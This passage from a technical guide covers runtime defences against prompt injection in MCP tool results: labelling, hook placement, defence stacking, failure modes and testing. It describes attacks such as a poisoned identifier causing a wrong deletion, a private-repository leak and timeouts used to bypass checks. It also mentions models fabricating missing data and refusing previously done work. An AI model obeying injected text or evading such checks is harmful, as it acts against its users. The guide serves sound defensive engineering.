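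On AgentDojo, basic labelling cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed. Kolluri and colleagues then built Prudentia, a version of FIDES in which the model takes the labels and policies into account when it plans. It completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help and cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. On another benchmark, WASP, it needed no approvals, but none of those tasks required the agent to act on what it read.

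Prudentia asks users fewer questions partly because it asks about data instead of actions. If an email contains ten tasks, Prudentia can ask the user to endorse the email once, after which all ten calls go ahead. But any instruction the user overlooks in that email then has the same authority as the user's own words, so endorsement suits a short message better than a long web page. The measurements come from runs without attacks, under the assumption that people approve the right calls, so they show how many questions users would face but not how well users would answer them.

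False facts are harder to deal with, because a label records where a statement came from, not whether it is true. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a user asked an agent to delete a discontinued product whose details it had saved earlier. The agent used the right tool for the request but deleted the wrong product, because the attacker had supplied the identifier in those details.

A host can catch this if it applies the trusted-action rule to the arguments as well as to the decision to call the tool. The identifier came from untrusted text, so the host would stop and ask. But some tasks need an argument from outside, such as the account number on an invoice. The host can compare that number with the company's records, or show the user the number and where it came from. If a false fact only changes the agent's answer, the host can still use the label to show the reader which source the answer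 relied on.

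## Where to install the checks and how to test them

A tool result passes through software that several parties control before it reaches the model. The information available to a check depends on where it runs, so a developer has to choose where to apply the schemas, screens and labels.

### What each place can see

| Place | Who controls it | What a check there can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
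| Server | The server's operator | Who wrote each field, if the service records it | The user's request, other servers' results, its own operator's dishonesty |
| Network gateway | Usually the organisation's security team | Traffic between many applications and remote servers | Servers running as local processes, and changes the framework makes later |
| Client library | Its maintainers and the host's developer | Every MCP message, local or remote | Tools that don't use MCP, and usually the conversation |
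| Agent framework | The host's developer | The result, the user's request and the next proposed call | Tools that the model provider runs itself |
| Model provider | The provider | All the text the model reads | Who wrote each part, unless the host passes that on |

Only the server is likely to have a record of who wrote each piece of text it relays, and GitHub's Lockdown mode depends on that information. A check on the server can therefore be very effective against attacks in text from third parties, but it's worthless if the server's operator is the attacker.

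A gateway lets an organisation apply one set of rules to many applications without relying on each developer to install the checks. Its main gap is traffic to local servers. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes how a host reads a configuration file and starts its MCP servers through ordinary launchers such as `npx` or `python`. The host and server then exchange messages inside one machine, so those messages never pass through a gateway on the company network. If the local server fetches a web page, that request may pass through the gateway, but the tool result the server makes from the page does not.

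An organisation can close the gap by changing each configuration entry to start a local proxy, which then starts the server. It first has to find the entries, and the search needs to cover both user profiles and project folders. The detector evaluated in *Detecting Shadow AI* read only the files in the user's profile and missed servers declared in a project's folder.

A gateway also inspects the result before the framework has converted it. Patodiya sent 18 test results through four frameworks and found 13 cases in which a framework changed or dropped something that a later program might need. Google's framework was the only one of the four to pass all the main tests. A result that passes the gateway's check may therefore differ from what the model reads. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* likewise argues for enforcement beyond the gateway.

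Model providers can train models to resist injection and screen what the models read. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells such screening as Bedrock Guardrails, but its *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* warns that data exchanged with tools flows outside the boundary Guardrails protects. AWS recommends adding three checkpoints in the agent's own code. Developers can't check a result this way before the model reads it if the provider calls the tool itself. For example, when OpenAI's API calls a remote MCP server, none of the developer's code runs between the result and the model.

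For most teams, the main check on results belongs in the host, just before it builds the request to the model. A gateway is a good second layer, mostly for enforcing rules about which servers and actions the organisation allows.

### Where existing defences cluster

*MCP-DPT* sorts 49 attacks by which of six layers should stop them: the model provider, the host, the client, the server, the network transport, or the registries that distribute servers. Each attack has a primary layer, where a defender could first prevent it, and a secondary layer, which limits the damage if prevention fails. For a rug pull, the primary defence is review at the registry and at approval, and the secondary defence is the host. The registry can examine only what the publisher submits, but the host is running when the tool changes its behaviour.

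The study compares the attacks with 13 existing defences. Eleven address tool poisoning, but none addresses control-flow hijack, in which misleading intermediate results divert the agent from its intended sequence of calls. Control-flow hijack is close to the problem a runtime check has to solve. At the host layer, the broadest product covers only 38% of the attacks.

"Covers" here means that a product's design could plausibly stop an attack, but nobody measured whether it does. The percentages are also unreliable in places. According to the study's text, only one product protects the network transport, but the summary table shows 25% coverage for each of two others. The same table lists ToolHive, a system for managing servers, as covering all six registry attacks, while the detailed table lists it as covering none. The layers are useful for deciding what to ask a supplier, but the percentages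 are a poor basis for choosing one.

### Inspection points in current frameworks

A developer needs a hook (a place in the framework where custom code runs) that can replace a tool result before the model receives it. A hook that only gets a copy for the log can't keep a bad result from reaching the model.

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, the check can run as an output tool guardrail. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, this runs after the tool and can accept the result, replace it with a rejection message or stop the run. It applies to function tools that the developer creates with `tool()`. It doesn't run on OpenAI's hosted tools or on the built-in tools for controlling a computer, running shell commands and applying patches. Developers don't create MCP tools with `tool()`, so they should either put the MCP call inside a function tool or test that the guardrail runs on it.

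The SDK's other guardrails have similar names but don't check tool results. An input guardrail checks the user's request to the first agent, and an output guardrail checks the final answer. By default, the TypeScript version runs input guardrails alongside the model, so a tool may run before the guardrail rejects the request. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect.

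LangChain's `wrap_tool_call` wrapper receives the request and a function that runs the tool, and the agent receives whatever message the wrapper returns. The wrapper can run the tool several times, which is useful when a lookup fails but could send the same email twice. LangChain also has an interceptor interface for MCP calls.

The text the model reads needs checking separately from the structured data. LangChain's newer MCP adapter, still in beta, attaches structured content for the application and keeps it out of that text. The adapter also passes a server's own error message to the model, so the wrapper has to inspect failed calls as well as successful ones.

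Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) has an after-tool callback that can modify a result before the agent receives it, as Google's *afterTool* confirms. Google's *ADK with Multimodal Tool Interaction* shows developers how to do this with an MCP server's responses.

ADK accepts a list of callbacks, but Google's *Types of Callbacks* explains that it stops at the first one that returns a result. If one callback removes invisible characters and returns the cleaned text, a second callback that looks for hidden instructions never runs. The same problem can arise between teams, because ADK's plugins apply to every agent in an application. Google's *Plugins* states that plugins run before an agent's own callbacks, and that ADK skips the rest if a plugin returns a value. A plugin that only tidies results could therefore cause ADK to skip another team's security check. The simplest remedy is a single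 callback that runs all the checks in order and returns once.

Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK also offers hooks that run before and after tool calls. A developer should check whether the installed version lets a hook replace a result, and for which kinds of tools.

A short test can settle this for any framework:

1. A test server returns a result that contains a unique marker.
2. The hook replaces the marker with a different one.
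3. The developer captures the request that the host sends to the model provider.
4. The request should contain the replacement, and the original marker should appear nowhere in it.

Patodiya captured requests locally in this way, which cost nothing because no model had to run. The developer should repeat the test for text, structured content and errors, and for every kind of tool in the deployment.

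### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft has packaged several of these checks in its Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source layer between an MCP client and its servers. It was in public preview in April 2026. The toolkit works at three points:

- It scans tool definitions for hidden instructions and imitated names before the agent sees them.
- Before each call, it applies written rules and allows the call, denies it or asks for approval.
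- After the call, it checks the server's response against content policies before returning it to the agent.

The rules give the same answer every time and typically add less than a millisecond per call. That figure doesn't include response inspection.

Microsoft supports the case for such a layer with an internal test of 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial. The only defence was a set of safety instructions in the prompt, and the policy violation rate was 26.67%. Microsoft describes this as more than one in four adversarial scenarios, which would be 12 out of 45. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 16% to 41%.

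The test supports Microsoft's view that instructions alone aren't a security boundary, but it isn't evidence that the toolkit works. The announcement doesn't give a violation rate with the toolkit running, or a detection or false-alarm rate for response inspection.

Microsoft acknowledges that the toolkit judges each call separately and doesn't yet recognise a harmful sequence of permitted calls. In the GitHub attack, a company's rules might allow an agent to read private repositories and to post in public ones. Stopping the leak takes a rule that connects the two actions, such as one that uses a label on the data. The toolkit also governs only what an agent does, not what it writes, so it would let a false answer to the user through.

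Microsoft counts seven of OWASP's ten MCP risks as fully covered and three as partly covered. One of the three is intent flow subversion, which involves instructions hidden in retrieved content. Deeper detection of those instructions was still on the roadmap in April, so a buyer concerned about tool results has reason to ask what has changed since.

### How one defence can break another

In *DEFENSE COMPOSER*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when developers combine defences. They built 65 stacks, each with one to four of 13 published defences, and ran them on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also wrote attacks aimed at three complete stacks.

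| Defences | Harmless tasks completed | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Tailored attacks that succeeded | Average time per harmless task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% | 14% to 44%, depending on the set | 15 seconds |
| Mark outside text, restrict the available tools | 77.5% | 0.4% | 8% | 23 seconds |
| Check proposed calls, delete command-like text | 50.0% | 0.0% | 11% | 935 seconds |
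| Mark outside text, neutralise suspicious text, check proposed calls, delete command-like text | 5.0% | 0.0% | 8% | 11 seconds |

The four-defence stack stopped every fixed attack but completed only two of 40 harmless tasks. Attacks can fail simply because the agent is too impaired to carry them out. The stack's short run times are also misleading, because many runs broke down early. Attackers who knew the stack succeeded as often as those who faced the two defences in the second row, but the comparison is rough because each stack faced a different set of attacks.

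Chen and colleagues attributed 30 of the 38 failed tasks to interactions between defences. Other tests showed how such conflicts arise. In one, the defence that marks outside text changed a file's identifier from `3` to `3SPM#@&#+`, so the file tool could not find the file. In another, the agent had to copy the title "Help me". The added markers made the title long enough for the text cleaner to process, and the cleaner deleted "Help" as a command. Cleaning the text before marking it fixed that case.

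A third conflict, which is harder to resolve, is that a check may need tool outputs that are safer to withhold from it. In one case, an agent had to post a message in the Slack channel with the most members. It read the membership lists and chose correctly, but the defence that checks calls blocked the message because it hadn't received the lists. Forwarding them solved the problem. However, Claude Code's auto mode withholds tool outputs from its action classifier so that hostile text can't influence the verdict. A reasonable compromise is to forward validated fields, such as the number of members, and leave out free text.

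Repairs helped, but only partly. When Chen and colleagues kept a record of where each cleaned passage came from, the four-defence stack completed 35% of harmless tasks instead of 5%, and still no fixed attack succeeded. They later turned their repairs into rules for a coding agent, which used them to repair six other stacks. Those stacks completed 87.2% of tasks under attack, compared with 71.9% when the agent had only the defences' source code.

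Pairs of defences that combined a text defence with a limit on tools or actions let through 1.7% of attacks on average, while pairs of text defences let through 7.1%. The pairs contained different products, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a team with one text filter should restrict the agent's actions before adding a second filter.

These results point to the following order:

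1. Save an unmodified copy of the result, with the server, tool and call it came from.
2. Check its size, content type and schema.
3. Clean and screen the free text, but leave identifiers, dates and amounts unchanged.
4. Add any markers for the model.
5. Compare the next proposed call with the user's original words and the validated fields that support it.

### When a checker fails

Checkers crash, time out and return verdicts that the host can't read, often for trivial reasons. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, a text-cleaning step fell back on another method 14 times in a single task, ten of them because of stray spaces at the end of a line.

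If a check doesn't finish and the host passes the result on anyway, the host fails open. An attacker may then be able to get around the check by sending a result that is long or hard to process, so that the check times out. If the host withholds the result, it fails closed, and the same attacker can stop the agent from working. For example, one badly formed bug report could stop the agent from reading a whole issue tracker.

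The right choice depends on what the agent could do next:

| What fails | What the host should do |
|---|---|
| Size or schema check | Withhold the result and return a fixed error |
| Text screen, when the agent can't change anything or send data out | Pass the result on as untrusted and tell the user that the check didn't run |
| Text screen, when the agent can send, delete or pay | Withhold the result, or pass it on and block those actions for the rest of the session |
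| Check on a consequential action | Block the action and ask the user |
| Store of pinned descriptions | Keep using tools already approved in this session, but admit no new or changed ones |

OpenAI recommends blocking a cybersecurity action (failing closed) when its review times out or is unavailable. The same advice suits any action that can't be undone. Such actions are becoming more common. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites an analysis in which tools that change something rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

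A framework's defaults may not match what the developer wants. OpenAI's *Release process/changelog* records that, from version 0.8.0 of the Python SDK, a failed call to a local MCP tool can return error text to the model instead of ending the run. A developer who wants the run to stop has to set `failure_error_function` to `None`, and do the same on any server that has its own handler.

In ADK, an error inside a plugin reaches the application as a `RuntimeError`, so the plugin fails closed unless the application catches the error and continues. But if a callback for tool errors returns an empty dictionary, ADK suppresses the error and gives the model that dictionary as the tool's result, with no sign of failure. Sethi and colleagues found that models sometimes make up the missing data in this situation.

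### A test procedure

The test should use the real host, framework, model version, servers and settings, with dummy accounts and data. If the host never calls the classifier on error messages, the classifier's benchmark score can't show it.

Testers should let attacks run to completion, as Shaikh and Montaruli did in their study, so they can tell an actual theft from a suspicious request. They can plant a dummy customer record, monitor the address an attack would send it to, and inspect the accounts for changed or deleted data. They should run separate attacks on every path in the inventory that reaches the model. Some attacks should try to produce a false answer, which monitoring the address won't detect.

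The tester should run each attack with the checks off as well. An attack that fails without them provides no evidence that they work.

The next step is to test the checks against an attacker who knows which defences are in place and in what order, and who can revise an attack after seeing it fail. Chen and colleagues had a language model do this, with up to five attempts per task. It got past each of three stacks of defences at least once in eight or ten tasks. Its attacks often resembled ordinary data, such as changed billing details, so a text filter had little to detect. Testers should report how many attempts the attacker had.

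The checks should be tested as much on harmless work as on attacks. The tester should take tasks from the users' real work and run them with and without the checks. The set should include emails that legitimately ask for something and documents that discuss prompt injection, because those are the most likely to cause false alarms. The tester should count false alarms per result and per session, and count completed tasks separately, because a defence can make a task fail without raising an alarm.

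Delay is meaningful only for tasks the agent finishes, because a stack that fails early would otherwise look fast. The median and the slowest 5% are both worth reporting, because a second model that reviews only doubtful results may barely change the median even if it greatly slows the tasks where it runs.

The tester should also make each checker fail, by stopping it, delaying its reply and corrupting its verdict, and confirm that the host responds as planned.

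A team has to repeat these tests when the model changes. Attack success varied so widely between models in Shaikh and Montaruli's study that an old result is weak evidence about a new model. A change of framework, server or rules is also a reason to retest. Providers can update a model without changing its name, so a team should fix the version where the provider allows it and run a small set of tests on a schedule. That set should include the harmless tasks, since an update can make a model refuse work it used to do.

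### What 720 failed attacks can prove

In the test that Anthropic commissioned for Claude Code's auto mode, none of 720 attempts succeeded. The true success rate could still be above zero, but a short calculation gives an upper bound.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

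p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 720, p is 0.4%. If the true error rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing no errors in 720 trials would be below 5%.

But the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If a model that resists a scenario once will always resist it, the other nine runs add no information, so n is only 72 and the bound rises to 4.1%. The right figure is probably between the two bounds, but we can't tell where, because estimating how closely the repeated runs agree would require at least some successful attempts.

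| Independent attempts, with no successes | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 72 | 4.1% |
| 240 | 1.2% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 720 | 0.4% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The formula also applies to false alarms. To show that a detector flags fewer than 0.1% of harmless results, a tester needs about 3,000 independent harmless results with no false alarms.

A rate of 0.4% may still be too high for an agent that strangers can contact freely. At that rate, 1,000 independent attempts would have a 98% chance of at least one success.

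Neither bound covers new kinds of attack, because the calculation assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the test. That assumption failed badly for Chen and colleagues' four-defence stack. None of 240 fixed attacks succeeded, which gives a bound of 1.2% on the success rate if the attacks were independent. When the researchers wrote attacks for that particular stack, eight out of 100 succeeded.

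### Acceptance checklist

Before accepting a runtime check, a reviewer should ask the developer for:

1. An inventory of every path by which a server's text reaches the model, including local servers declared in project folders, with the check that covers each path.
2. A captured model request for each kind of tool, showing that the checked text has replaced the original.
3. The order of the checks, and the unmodified data that each one receives.
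4. A rule for what happens when each checker fails, and a test record showing that the host follows it.
5. Results of executed attacks on each path, with the checks on and off.
6. Results of attacks adapted to the whole stack, with the number of attempts allowed.
7. The share of harmless tasks completed, with the checks on and off. A low attack success rate without this figure is not enough.
8. False alarms per result and per session, measured on the deployment's own data.
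9. The median delay and the slowest 5%, for completed tasks only.
10. The number of independent attack scenarios, and the upper bound that follows from it.
11. The exact versions of the model, framework, servers and rules, and a list of the changes that require a retest.
12. The name of the person who receives the alerts and has the authority to disconnect a server.
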